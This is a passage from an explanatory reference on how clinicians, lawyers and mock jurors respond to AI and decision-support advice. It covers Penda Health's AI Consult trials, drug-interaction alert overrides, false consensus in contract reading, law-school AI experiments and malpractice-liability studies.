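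Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits rated officers with the tool higher on diagnosis, treatment plans and completeness of notes. Some of this improvement may be in the note-taking, because AI Consult prompts officers to record more and the experts rated what they recorded. Prescribing changed less. Among patients with a fever of at least 38°C, 76% received antibiotics in the group with the tool and 79% in the group without it.

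### A thousand red alerts

Six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed the advice in 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated 91.8% of it definitely (49.4%) or mostly (42.4%) safe and appropriate, 4.0% neutral, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

The panel considered the officer's response justified in 28.4% of cases. This figure covers every response, including full acceptance, so it is not the share of overrides that were right. The trial's flow diagram gives the underlying counts.

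| Officer's response | Alerts | Justified | Not justified | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 | 180 | 15 | 92% |
| Followed partly | 573 | 86 | 487 | 15% |
| Not followed | 232 | 18 | 214 | 8% |
| All responses | 1,000 | 284 | 716 | 28% |

The panel judged only 18 of the 232 complete rejections justified, so the overall figure overstates how often overrides were justified. Most of the unjustified responses came from officers who took some of the advice. For example, an alert might recommend a malaria test and a different antibiotic, and the officer might order the test but keep the original antibiotic. Whether that matters depends on which part of the advice the officer left out, and the counts don't include that detail.

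Officers may also have had reasons they didn't write down, such as a patient refusing a blood test or being unable to pay for it. One officer whom Korom and colleagues surveyed complained that the tool showed red for injections even after the officer had recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep any medicine down. A reviewer reading that note could see why the officer had rejected the advice, but couldn't recognise a good reason that nobody had recorded.

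The officers completely rejected 17 of the 42 pieces of advice that the panel rated unsafe or inappropriate (40%), compared with 22% of the advice it rated safe. They followed 9 of the 42 fully and 16 partly, so more than half of this advice had some influence on care, or at least matched what the officer did.

An earlier review of Penda's records found a similar problem. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports on physicians' examination of 1,469 records from July to September 2024, before the second version of the tool. Officers left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits, but 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations that the physicians identified (58%) appeared in the final notes.

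The paper calls this an asymmetry between the adoption of harmful and beneficial advice. However, some of the unchanged notes may have needed no change, and some officers may have planned the harmful treatment before they asked the tool. In 118 visits, a risk in the officer's first notes was completely gone from the final version, compared with 67 visits with harmful advice in the notes. The counts alone can't show whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

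### Coaching and two deaths

Before the randomised trial, Penda gave the second version of AI Consult to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool recorded the alerts it would have shown but didn't display them. Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits from this rollout, which ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025. They needed the comparison because a clinician may correct a problem before the end of a visit without any warning.

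A visit counted as "left in red" if the model's last check of at least one part of the notes was still red. At first, 35–40% of visits were left in red whether or not clinicians saw the alerts. Penda then appointed respected colleagues at each clinic to promote the tool and coach others every week. It also sent each clinician their own rate and their rank among their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts but stayed at 40% among those who did not.

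The fall reflects both coaching and technical repairs, because in the first month Penda was also fixing slow responses and red alerts that didn't always appear. Outside physicians who reviewed a sample of visits found a similar pattern in treatment errors. These were 4% less common with the tool than without it in the first month, a difference that chance could explain, and 13% less common afterwards.

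Among clinicians who saw the alerts, the share of visits in which the first check of any part of the notes was red also fell, from 45% to 35%, but it stayed at 45–50% in the silent group. The clinicians who saw the alerts may have learned to avoid common mistakes, or may only have learned what a note had to contain to avoid a red alert.

Ranking clinicians by how often they leave an alert red counts justified overrides as failures. Among visits in which the diagnosis stayed red, the outside physicians found a significant diagnostic error in 46%, compared with 35% when it stayed yellow and 21% when it was green. Red was therefore a useful warning, but the physicians found no significant error in more than half of the diagnoses left red, and they judged about one in five green diagnoses wrong or seriously incomplete. These ratings are rough, because two physicians who rated the same visit often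 disagreed about whether it contained an error.

The 2026 panel found only 8% of complete rejections justified, a seemingly much harsher verdict, but on a different question. An officer who skips a sensible test may still have the right diagnosis, so one reviewer could call the decision unjustified and another could find no diagnostic error.

Penda received 12 patient safety reports during the rollout, two of which involved deaths, one in each group. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate died after seeing a clinician who couldn't see the alerts. The tool had silently recorded several red alerts that called for a closer examination of the heart and lungs. The other patient who died was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The infant's clinician had the tool, and it had produced red alerts that recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing.

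Nobody knows whether the infant's clinician saw those alerts, because the death happened early in the rollout, when red alerts weren't reliably visible and the system didn't yet record acknowledgements. The case shouldn't be counted as an override, since the clinician may not have seen the advice. Korom and colleagues report that correct use of the tool might have prevented both deaths.

OpenAI funded this study, took part in the analysis and employed several of its authors. The Gates Foundation funded the 2026 trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance for the tool, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

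### Warnings about drug interactions

Hospitals had extensive experience with ignored warnings before language models arrived. Prescribing software has long warned doctors when two drugs may be dangerous together. For example, some antibiotics increase the risk of bleeding in patients who take warfarin, a blood thinner. The doctor can cancel the prescription or override the warning, often by choosing a reason from a list.

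Clinicians override an estimated 79.8% of drug-drug interaction alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), according to *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a preprint by O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) that covers 44 studies. The share of overrides that reviewers considered inappropriate ranged from 3.2% in one study to over 90% in another. Only five of the studies assessed what happened to patients.

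Part of this range comes from the way researchers judge overrides. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 earlier studies, each with its own criteria. Reviewers judged 82% of overrides of drug interaction warnings appropriate in one study of intensive care patients, and none appropriate in another. Reviewers in the same study usually agreed closely with one another, so careless judging is an unlikely explanation. The studies probably also differed in their warnings and patients.

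One of the commonest reasons for an override was "will monitor as recommended". A doctor who chooses it may believe the warning and order extra blood tests while still prescribing both drugs. She has accepted the software's reading of the risk and rejected only the suggestion to avoid the combination. The log counts this as an override, but Penda's reviewers might have put it under "followed partly". (She may also click the reason without meaning it, because it is quick and would look sensible if a lawyer later examined the record.)

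This makes it misleading to compare the 79.8% with the 23.2% of red alerts that Penda's officers didn't follow at all. If Penda had counted everything short of full acceptance as an override, its rate would have been 80.5%.

### Why alert fatigue is hard to measure

A common explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to warnings after seeing too many irrelevant ones. A doctor who dismisses twenty irrelevant warnings in a morning may dismiss the twenty-first without reading it, even if it concerns a dangerous drug combination. Researchers can't tell from an override rate whether this has happened, because a doctor who dismisses only irrelevant warnings can have the same rate as one who dismisses warnings at random.

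Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined a measure of alert fatigue. That review used the number of alerts, which may cause fatigue but does not show that it occurred. Ten of the reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

The paper also shows how a different problem can look like fatigue. In a study of outpatient prescribing by Nanji and colleagues, which Poly and colleagues include in their review, doctors overrode 77% of allergy warnings, 60% of interaction warnings and 29% of warnings about duplicate drugs. If doctors had stopped reading warnings, these rates should have been similar. Reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but just 12% of the interaction overrides. Ray and colleagues suggest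 that doctors may have underestimated the danger of interactions, or that the warnings were poorly designed. In that case, stating the danger more clearly might work better than cutting the number of warnings, which might not help much and could remove some that mattered.

One proposal is to measure alert fatigue as a lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. Suppose doctors respond appropriately to 80% of warnings in January but only 60% by June, although their workload and the quality of the warnings haven't changed. That fall would suggest fatigue, whereas a steady 60% from the start would suggest some other problem. The proposal still needs testing, and it requires someone to judge the responses repeatedly, which takes much more work than counting clicks.

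In Penda's 2025 figures, clinicians left fewer alerts red as the weeks passed, which is the opposite of what alert fatigue would cause. But the rollout lasted only 11 weeks, and some clinicians complained of too many alerts. The clinicians who most often left alerts red also began to leave more of them red again towards the end. Korom and colleagues suspect that this group was generally disengaged.

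### Dismissed warnings and accepted diagnoses

Clinicians dismiss most drug-interaction warnings at work, yet doctors in experiments often adopt a wrong diagnosis from a machine. Several explanations for this seemingly odd difference are plausible, but some have stronger evidence than others.

Part of the contrast comes from how the responses are counted. The doctor from the start of this reference agrees with the software in 80 of 100 cases and switches to its answer in 5 of the other 20. If the software shows her a diagnosis every time, her adherence is 85%. If it warns her only when it disagrees with her, the log contains 20 warnings and 15 overrides, an override rate of 75%, even though she makes the same decisions. Nobody can calculate how much of the real contrast this explains without knowing what clinicians would have decided unaided.

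Timing may also matter. A drug warning usually arrives after the doctor has chosen the drug, while a suggested diagnosis may arrive before the doctor has formed an opinion. Everett and colleagues tested the order of advice on written cases and found that final decisions were somewhat better when the AI answered first. Penda noticed a related problem in its clinics when an early design waited until the patient was leaving for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda moved the checks earlier but didn't compare the two designs in a controlled study.

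The most familiar explanation for overrides is that the warnings are irrelevant, and it has some support because reviewers consider many overrides appropriate. It fits Penda less well, because officers there completely rejected 22% of the advice that the panel rated safe and appropriate. Safe advice can still be unhelpful, though, as suggested by Njeri's estimate that one recommendation in two was useful.

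Another possible explanation is the extra work an alert can create. Accepting a suggested diagnosis in an experiment takes a few words, while acting on a warning may mean another examination, a test the patient has to pay for or a call to the pharmacy. In the 2025 rollout, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it, and the gap grew with the number of checks. The longer visits fit this explanation but don't test it, because difficult patients also lead to more checks. In the 2026 trial, the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

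A clinician at work may also know more than the software, because she can see that a child is alert and drinking well even if she hasn't typed it in. In a written case, she and the software usually have the same facts, so she has less reason to trust her own judgment over the machine's. None of the Penda studies tested this, but they provide evidence that support from managers and colleagues can change behaviour, because the left-in-red rate fell by about half after the coaching and repairs.

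The contrast is also less sharp than it looks from the headline figures, because both errors occur in both settings. In daily care, Penda's officers at least partly followed 25 of 42 unsafe or inappropriate recommendations, and in experiments, doctors often failed to benefit from correct advice.

A better comparison would use the same clinicians and software, and decide at random whether the software comments on every patient or only when it disagrees. It would also need a record of each clinician's first decision, which can be kept in a working clinic. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, had health workers at two Nigerian clinics draft a care plan for each patient, then let them revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinics assessed and treated the same patients and judged the plans without knowing which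 ones the model had influenced.

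## Experiments with lawyers and surveys of them

People tend to assume that others read a contract the way they do, so they can easily miss a second meaning. Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008), in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, tested this on 120 people queuing at a concession stand in a park and on 64 state and federal judges at a conference. On average, the judges expected about 70% of other judges to agree with them, even when few did.

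### Overestimating agreement

Each participant read about one of two insurance disputes. In the first, workers who tested sandblasting equipment fell ill after breathing contaminated sand, and participants had to say whether "pollution" had caused the harm. In the second, a ski resort used dynamite to level ground and the shock damaged a neighbour's house, and participants had to say whether this was "earth movement". Courts have disagreed about both terms. Participants answered yes, no or "can't decide", then estimated how many out of 100 people would give the same answer. Judges made this estimate about other judges. The table leaves out participants who couldn't decide.

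| Participants and term | Answer | Share who gave it | Average estimate of that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople, pollution | Yes | 45.0% | 60.5% |
| | No | 41.7% | 63.4% |
| Laypeople, earth movement | Yes | 40.0% | 67.4% |
| | No | 40.0% | 63.1% |
| Judges, pollution | Yes | 12.1% | 69.5% |
| | No | 60.6% | 68.8% |
| Judges, earth movement | Yes | 22.6% | 71.0% |
| | No | 71.0% | 72.5% |

The laypeople split almost evenly, but people on each side thought they were in a clear majority. For half of the laypeople, a "yes" meant that the insurer had to pay, and for the other half it meant that the insurer didn't. This made no significant difference, so sympathy for one party is an unlikely explanation.

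The judges agreed with one another more than the laypeople did. The 22 judges who said that the blast was not earth movement estimated their support almost exactly. The 7 who said that it was earth movement were just as sure that they were in the majority, but they overestimated their support by nearly 50 percentage points. These are small groups, particularly the 4 judges who answered "yes" on pollution. Still, the similar estimates suggest that a judge can't tell from her own sense of what is normal whether most others agree with her.

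False consensus bias can change the result of a case. Courts generally consider outside evidence of what the parties meant only if the wording is ambiguous, so a judge who wrongly thinks that everyone shares her reading may refuse to hear that evidence. Solan and colleagues recommend that judges treat disagreement among courts as a sign of ambiguity. They also cite an experiment in which people who had just learned about the bias showed it anyway, so a general warning to lawyers might not help much.

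A specific warning might help with some clauses. In an English case from 1864, a contract called for cotton to arrive from Bombay on a ship named Peerless, but two ships of that name sailed in 1863, one in October and one in December. Once the parties knew about the second ship, neither could deny that the name fitted both. Similarly, a lawyer who has overlooked business days in the delivery clause from the start of this reference will probably recognise the alternative as soon as software points it out. A warning is less likely to help with "earth movement", because everyone agrees that a mudslide counts but people disagree about what else does. A lawyer who sees the other reading may think it is wrong.

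Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, repeated the test with 1,380 recruits and 25 insurance terms. In one example, a policy covered "damage from wind speeds of at least 55 mph", and strong winds drove waves from a lake into a house. Across the disputed cases, participants overestimated agreement with their own answer by 15.3 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 14.1 to 16.5). The error varied a lot between clauses, and participants sometimes slightly underestimated agreement where most people agreed.

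The researchers sorted the cases beforehand into clear and controversial ones, but they sometimes guessed wrong. For some clauses, people gave much the same answers whichever version they read. A language model given no examples couldn't reliably predict which clauses would divide people either. It improved when the researchers showed it some of their data, but was still far from reliable. That model is now several years old, but contract software has to make the same prediction before it can warn anyone about an unclear clause.

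Neither experiment included advice from a machine. But if a lawyer already thinks her reading is the normal one, she'll probably take the same reading from software as confirmation and have even less reason to look for another.

### Summaries and highlighting

Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, tested AI help on 206 students from nine US law schools. The students read three complaints (the documents that start lawsuits), answered questions about the facts and legal claims, and said whether the plaintiff should win. The researchers randomly assigned them a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting, both or neither. The highlighting was darkest on the words that had most influenced the summary.

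Students without AI took 1,338 seconds on average, or about 22 minutes. Those with highlighting alone took 941 seconds, about 30% less. The summary alone saved no measurable time. Students with both kinds of help were slower than those with only highlighting, though this difference could be due to chance. Accuracy was nearly the same in all four groups, between 85.4% and 87.7%.

It isn't clear why highlighting helped. Students who had it didn't do better on the questions whose answers were highlighted, and they scrolled to the end of the complaints as often as students without it. The students had no time limit, so they could keep looking until they found the right passage, and highlighting may have made them faster rather than more accurate.

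In one complaint, about a contract, the plaintiff alleged that the defendants had breached a company's operating agreement by taking out a mortgage and admitting new members without consent. The summary presented this allegation as fact. A careless reader might have taken the breach as settled, but students who saw summaries didn't rate the plaintiffs' cases as significantly stronger or weaker than other students did. This is mildly reassuring about students who have the full document beside the summary, but a busy lawyer might read only the summary.

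The researchers removed wrong AI output in advance, so the experiment shows nothing about how students respond to it. Two attorneys each rated the AI's summaries of 100 complaints, and the researchers chose from the 58 that both considered good enough to publish. The attorneys disagreed about another 33 and both rejected the remaining 9. Those 42 summaries would have been useful for testing whether students notice a bad one.

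Nielsen and colleagues came closer to testing this in an earlier study of the same tool, in which two legally trained employees checked AI summaries for errors and style. The same kind of highlighting cut their time from 148 to 83 seconds per complaint, and they said they trusted the summaries more. But the study did not measure how many errors they missed, so it is unclear whether the extra trust was justified. Two of the four researchers who ran the 2024 experiment worked for Thomson Reuters, which makes the tool, while the university ETH Zurich paid for the experiment under a contract that protected the researchers' independence.

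### AI at the start and at the end

In autumn 2025, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz ran a trial with about 100 second- and third-year students at the University of Minnesota Law School. The students worked on one assignment in four stages, and the researchers randomly assigned them to use AI from the start or only for the final revision. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the stages and time limits. It was written by a consultant who commented on a draft of the researchers' paper.

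| Stage | Time limit | AI from the outset | AI for revision only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the law from five sources | 75 minutes | AI | No AI |
| Answer six questions from memory | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Apply the law to a client's problem | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise the client memo | 20 minutes | AI | AI |

The students who had AI in the first stage used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers told them to upload the sources, ask for a synthesis, then read the sources themselves and check the result. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, these students' summaries were 50% to 70% better than the others'. They also finished sooner.

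The researchers then had both groups work without AI. They had predicted that students who had relied on it earlier would understand the law less well and struggle to apply it. But according to *To AI or not to AI…* (2026), which reproduces the paper's abstract, early use of AI didn't reduce comprehension, and the students who had used it wrote better memos about the client's problem.

Schwarcz said on the American Arbitration Association podcast *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that the advantage on the client memo disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of each student's first memo. He concluded that AI had helped students understand the law, and that they kept this understanding when they no longer had AI. He also told Law360, in *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, that using AI well "can also make you a better lawyer".

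A simpler explanation is that students could consult their first memo while they wrote about the client, so those who had used AI were working from better notes. Better notes would produce the same statistical pattern as better understanding. The questions answered from memory are a better test of understanding because students had no notes. The only result given in the abstract is that comprehension did not fall, and six questions could easily be too few to detect a small difference. It would have been interesting to give half the students in each group somebody else's notes for the third stage.

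A reader of Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) objected that students without AI didn't have time to both absorb the sources and write a memo. One of the researchers replied that the sources came to only 12 pages and that students without AI had used 69 of their 75 minutes on average. He thought this showed that they had enough time. But the 69-minute average could equally mean that many were writing until shortly before the deadline, and he acknowledged that the trial couldn't separate reading time from writing time.

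In the last stage, everyone used AI to revise the client memo. Weak memos got better, but strong memos got worse. Schwarcz speculates that tired students with 20 minutes left deferred too much to the AI, which can make a careful phrase vague or ambiguous. He adds that writers easily overlook ambiguity in their own text because they know what they meant, the same weakness Solan and colleagues found in readers.

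If he is right, the strong students failed to override bad edits. For example, changing "within 30 days after receipt of notice" to "within 30 days of notice" in a contract would save two words but bring back an ambiguity that the drafter had removed. However, a mark for the whole memo can't show which edits a student accepted or rejected, or whether a few bad edits outweighed many good ones.

Uneven marking could also partly explain the split between strong and weak memos. Suppose two memos both deserve 70 points, but a marker gives one 75 and the other 65. If a second marking gives both 70, the strong memo seems to have got worse and the weak one better, even though neither has changed. The trial had no group that revised without AI, so it can't show how much of the change came from the AI, from uneven marking or from tiredness.

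### Errors left in the finished work

Language models can invent cases, quotations and facts, which researchers call hallucinations. An earlier Minnesota trial looked for them in law students' AI-assisted work. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested o1-preview, a general model from OpenAI, and Vincent AI, a legal product that retrieves relevant sources before it answers. It reports that Vincent AI didn't introduce more hallucinations.

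That is good news for clients, who receive only the finished work, but it is weaker evidence of how carefully the students checked. Students who remove nine of the ten cases a tool invented hand in work with one invented case, and so do students who miss the only case their tool invented. To tell these apart, researchers would have to save what the tool produced and compare it with what the student handed in.

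Studies that measure only overall quality have the same limitation. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) summarises the first Minnesota trial of legal drafting, in which 59 students worked much faster with GPT-4 but the quality of their work changed little. A nearly unchanged average could mean that the AI made few errors, that students caught most of them, or that its good suggestions offset the errors students missed.

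The 2026 paper also presents its own randomised trial of an AI system for reviewing debt-collection cases, in which a court may rule against a defendant who hasn't responded. It reports clear gains in speed and accuracy, and suggests that the trial may be the first study of people working with AI on a legal task to find both. The accuracy gain doesn't show how often people rejected the system's mistakes, because it measures only final accuracy.

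Experiments with working lawyers are scarcer. The same paper mentions a test of an AI tool that checks whether datasets comply with their licences, a task fairly close to contract review. Four intellectual-property lawyers saved a lot of time with the tool, but the researchers didn't measure any change in accuracy.

### Two-thirds have corrected AI output

Surveys reach more working lawyers than these experiments do. Paragon Legal, a company that supplies lawyers to corporate legal departments, surveyed more than 250 legal professionals about AI on in-house teams. ABA Journal's *Nearly half of in-house legal professionals report internal conflict because of AI* reports that two-thirds of them had needed to override or correct legal information from AI. Paragon has an interest in showing that companies still need lawyers, although this doesn't make the answers wrong.

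The two-thirds figure is the share of people who have corrected AI, whereas an override rate is the share of suggestions that people override. Someone who has corrected AI once in a year counts the same as someone who corrects it every morning. The more output people see, the more likely they are to have corrected some of it, even if they rarely disagree with the software.

If everyone in the survey has the same chance *p* of correcting any one output, the chance of having corrected at least one of *n* outputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table shows the values of *p* at which two-thirds of people would have made at least one correction.

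| Outputs each person has seen | Correction rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10.4% |
| 100 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

The same survey result could therefore fit a correction rate of one in ten or one in a thousand. Real users also differ in how much they use AI and how carefully they check its output, which makes the rate even harder to estimate.

"Override or correct" also covers very different actions. A lawyer might fix a wrong date, rewrite a clumsy sentence or reject the AI's interpretation of a clause, and only the last is a choice between interpretations. The survey can't show whether the corrections were right or why the other third made none. They may have had accurate output, used AI very little or failed to notice its mistakes. Lawyers have a duty to check AI output before they rely on it, so a lawyer who uses it every day and has never corrected anything is probably more worrying than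 one who often does.

Other answers are more useful as evidence of attitudes. Only one in five respondents had high trust in AI-generated legal work, and nearly three in five weren't comfortable submitting AI-drafted documents to a regulator or court. 45% said final contract approval was off limits for AI, but about a quarter said their departments had fully automated risk flagging. In those departments, a lawyer may make the final decision on a contract without ever looking at a clause the software didn't flag.

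### An experiment on choosing between readings

None of these studies measures whether lawyers choose well between competing readings that software has flagged. The students in the Minnesota trials wrote memos, Nielsen's students found facts, and Solan's judges interpreted clauses without software. Logs of accepted and rejected redlines could provide an override rate for real contracts, but that rate alone wouldn't show whether the lawyers chose well. A lawyer may reject an accurate redline because the other side would never agree to it or because the point isn't worth an argument.

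An experiment could copy the main features of the medical trials. The participants should be practising lawyers, since Nielsen and colleagues cite two studies in which law students and judges behaved differently on legal tasks. Each lawyer would read perhaps a dozen short contracts and write down what the disputed clause meant, any other meaning she thought reasonable, and her estimate of how many of 100 lawyers would agree with her. She would see the software's answer only after writing these down, and would then make a final decision.

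Some contracts would need a right answer that nobody could seriously dispute. For example, researchers could add definitions to the delivery clause so that "days" means business days and a notice takes effect on receipt. For a notice posted on 1 June and received on 4 June, the deadline would then be 16 July. If the software gave 1 July, a lawyer who read the definitions could prove it wrong. Researchers could plant errors like this in the software's answers for three of the contracts, then count how often lawyers abandoned a right answer for a wrong one and how often those who started with a wrong answer accepted a right one.

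Other contracts would contain clauses that have divided real courts, such as the lease in *Walters v. National Properties*, with names and dates changed so that nobody recognises the case. Marking a lawyer wrong for choosing the reading that eventually lost would be unfair, since two courts chose it too. A better measure is whether she noticed both readings and found an action that was safe under either. For the tenant, that meant getting the cheque to the landlord within 30 days of the landlord mailing the notice. If the contract was still a draft, she could reword the clause, and other lawyers who didn't know which group she was in could check whether it was still ambiguous.

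The researchers would randomly assign the lawyers to three groups. One would see a single interpretation from the software, another would see several in no particular order, and a third would review the contract again without help. The third group matters because people sometimes correct themselves on a second look, which complicated Everett's trial with clinicians. The researchers could also let some lawyers skip the first answer, to test whether writing it down makes people stick to it.

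Such a trial might need only about 90 lawyers, 45 in each group. Suppose lawyers accept 60% of wrong answers when they see one reading and 40% when they see several. Researchers would need about 95 independent judgments per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Each lawyer would see three planted errors, so 32 lawyers per group would provide enough judgments if they were all independent. But each lawyer's three responses would probably be similar, which is why the estimate is higher. The trial would need still more lawyers if many of them misread the clauses before seeing the software's answer, because they would have no right answer to abandon.

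Seeing several readings of a clause might correct a lawyer's belief that everyone agrees with her, which a general warning about the bias apparently doesn't do. It might also make her less sure of a reading that the definitions plainly support. To help separate these effects, researchers could compare lawyers' estimates of agreement with how many actually agreed, both on the clauses that had divided courts and on the ones with a single right answer.

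## Mock-jury experiments on who is blamed

A doctor who overrides diagnostic software and turns out to be wrong may have to defend the decision in court. Past verdicts offer little guidance, because most malpractice claims settle out of court and the rest can take years. Researchers instead ask members of the public to judge a doctor whose patient came to harm, and vary only what the software advised or how the doctor used it.

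Mock-jury experiments on decision aids predate today's AI. In *Physician evaluation following medical errors* (Pezzo, 2006), 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates read about a doctor who made a mistake. They blamed the doctor less if he had followed a computerised decision aid than if he had used no aid, and about as much if he had defied the aid as if he had used none. *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2008) used a filmed trial about possible appendicitis. The aid made no difference to whether jurors thought the doctor had met the standard of care, but those who found against him wanted a harsher punishment if he had defied the aid.

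### Accepting or rejecting an unusual dose

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer describe what they believed was the first experiment on liability for using AI that tailors treatment to the patient. In March 2020, about 2,000 US adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. Her physician either accepted the recommendation or rejected it and gave the other dose. The treatment harmed her in all four versions. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means less blame.

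*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 repeat of the experiment with members of the public in the United States and Germany. The researchers also recruited German physicians, because German courts appoint medical experts whose opinions often decide the case.

| Physician's decision | Dose given | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German physicians |
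|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepted unusual advice | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected unusual advice | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected standard advice | Unusual | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

Legal scholars had expected a physician who rejected unusual AI advice to be safe, since she gave the treatment most of her colleagues would have given. In the 2020 experiment, mock jurors rated her slightly below a physician who accepted the same advice. In the later US sample, the gap was 0.13 points, which could easily be due to chance. Rejecting unusual advice seems neither to protect a doctor from blame nor clearly to add to it, so she can decide on medical grounds.

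Rejecting standard advice lowered the physician's rating much more, by 1.90 points in 2020 and 0.71 in 2023. But that physician both went against the AI and gave a nonstandard dose, and jurors might dislike either. Comparing physicians who gave the same dose separates the two effects. In 2020 the AI's support raised her rating by 1.22 points whichever dose she gave, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points whatever the AI had advised. In the 2023 US sample the two figures were 0.42 and 0.29. People therefore gave some weight to both, and more to the AI's agreement than to standard practice.

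The smaller figures in 2023 might mean Americans had become less impressed by AI, but the wording of the question had also changed slightly, and the researchers excluded nearly half of the US participants, compared with about a third in 2020. Most of those excluded in 2020 had failed questions that checked whether they understood the story. Including these participants didn't change the result, but their errors suggest that some real jurors may also lose track of who recommended what.

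The German physicians were more lenient than either group of laypeople, and they judged accepting the unusual dose to be as reasonable as accepting the standard one. They all came from four academic hospitals, so they may not be typical of the experts that courts appoint.

### A brain bleed that the AI flagged or missed

The dosing experiments had no version without AI, so they can't show whether agreeing with it reduces blame or disagreeing with it adds blame. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in *NEJM AI* that included a version without AI. Michael Bernstein and his colleagues presented two malpractice cases to 1,334 US adults. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, a radiologist missed lung cancer and the patient died after a delay in treatment. Participants answered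 yes or no to whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff.

The table gives the brain bleed results, with exact percentages from *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Cheng and Shroff, 2025).

| The AI's role | Sided with the plaintiff |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
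| AI also missed it, error rate disclosed | 34.0% |
| AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, the share of mock jurors who sided with the plaintiff was about 6 percentage points lower than when there was no AI, a difference that chance could explain. The share was about 17 points higher when the radiologist had contradicted a correct AI. The lung cancer case followed the same pattern, with 78.7% siding with the plaintiff when the AI had flagged the cancer, compared with about 64% or 65% when there was no AI or the AI had missed it too.

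This differs from Pezzo's result, in which following the aid reduced blame compared with working alone, and defying it made no difference. Both studies found a gap in blame between doctors who agreed with the machine and doctors who didn't, but they differ on how each group compares with doctors working alone. Perhaps people in 2006 saw a computer aid as an extra precaution, while people now expect the computer to be right. Bernstein suggests that many people think AI "is magic" and makes no mistakes.

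The disclosed error rate was a false omission rate of 1%, meaning that 1 in 100 scans the AI called normal had a bleed. When jurors were told this rate, support for the plaintiff fell from 50.0% to 34.0% in the bleed case and to 56.4% in the lung cancer case. Bernstein thinks error rates help the radiologist because they remind people that AI isn't perfect. But 1% is also a very low rate, so jurors may have concluded that a bleed the AI missed was hard to see, or that the radiologist had good reason to trust the AI. A false omission rate of 20% would show more plainly that AI makes mistakes, but it might make the radiologist look worse for agreeing with the AI.

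Another group read that the AI had flagged the abnormality and that half of its flags were false alarms. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, disclosing error rates made people judge radiologists less harshly when the AI had contradicted them. This makes sense, because a radiologist who believed every flag from such a system would be wrong about half of them. Before its lawyers could use error rates this way, a hospital would need to know those of its own system, which vary with how common the condition is among its patients.

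### One reading or two

The same team then tested whether a radiologist could disagree with the AI with less risk of being blamed. In a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old patient with signs of a stroke. The treating doctor needed to rule out a bleed before giving t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make bleeding worse. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleed, and the drug caused permanent brain damage.

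In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing that the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI, then again after seeing the flag, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of participants found a breach of duty after the single reading and 53% after the double reading. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) gives the counts as 106 of 142 and 74 of 140. By these counts, the first group was about 41% more likely to side with the plaintiff, a little below Penn State's figure of "almost 50%". The difference between the groups is about 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33).

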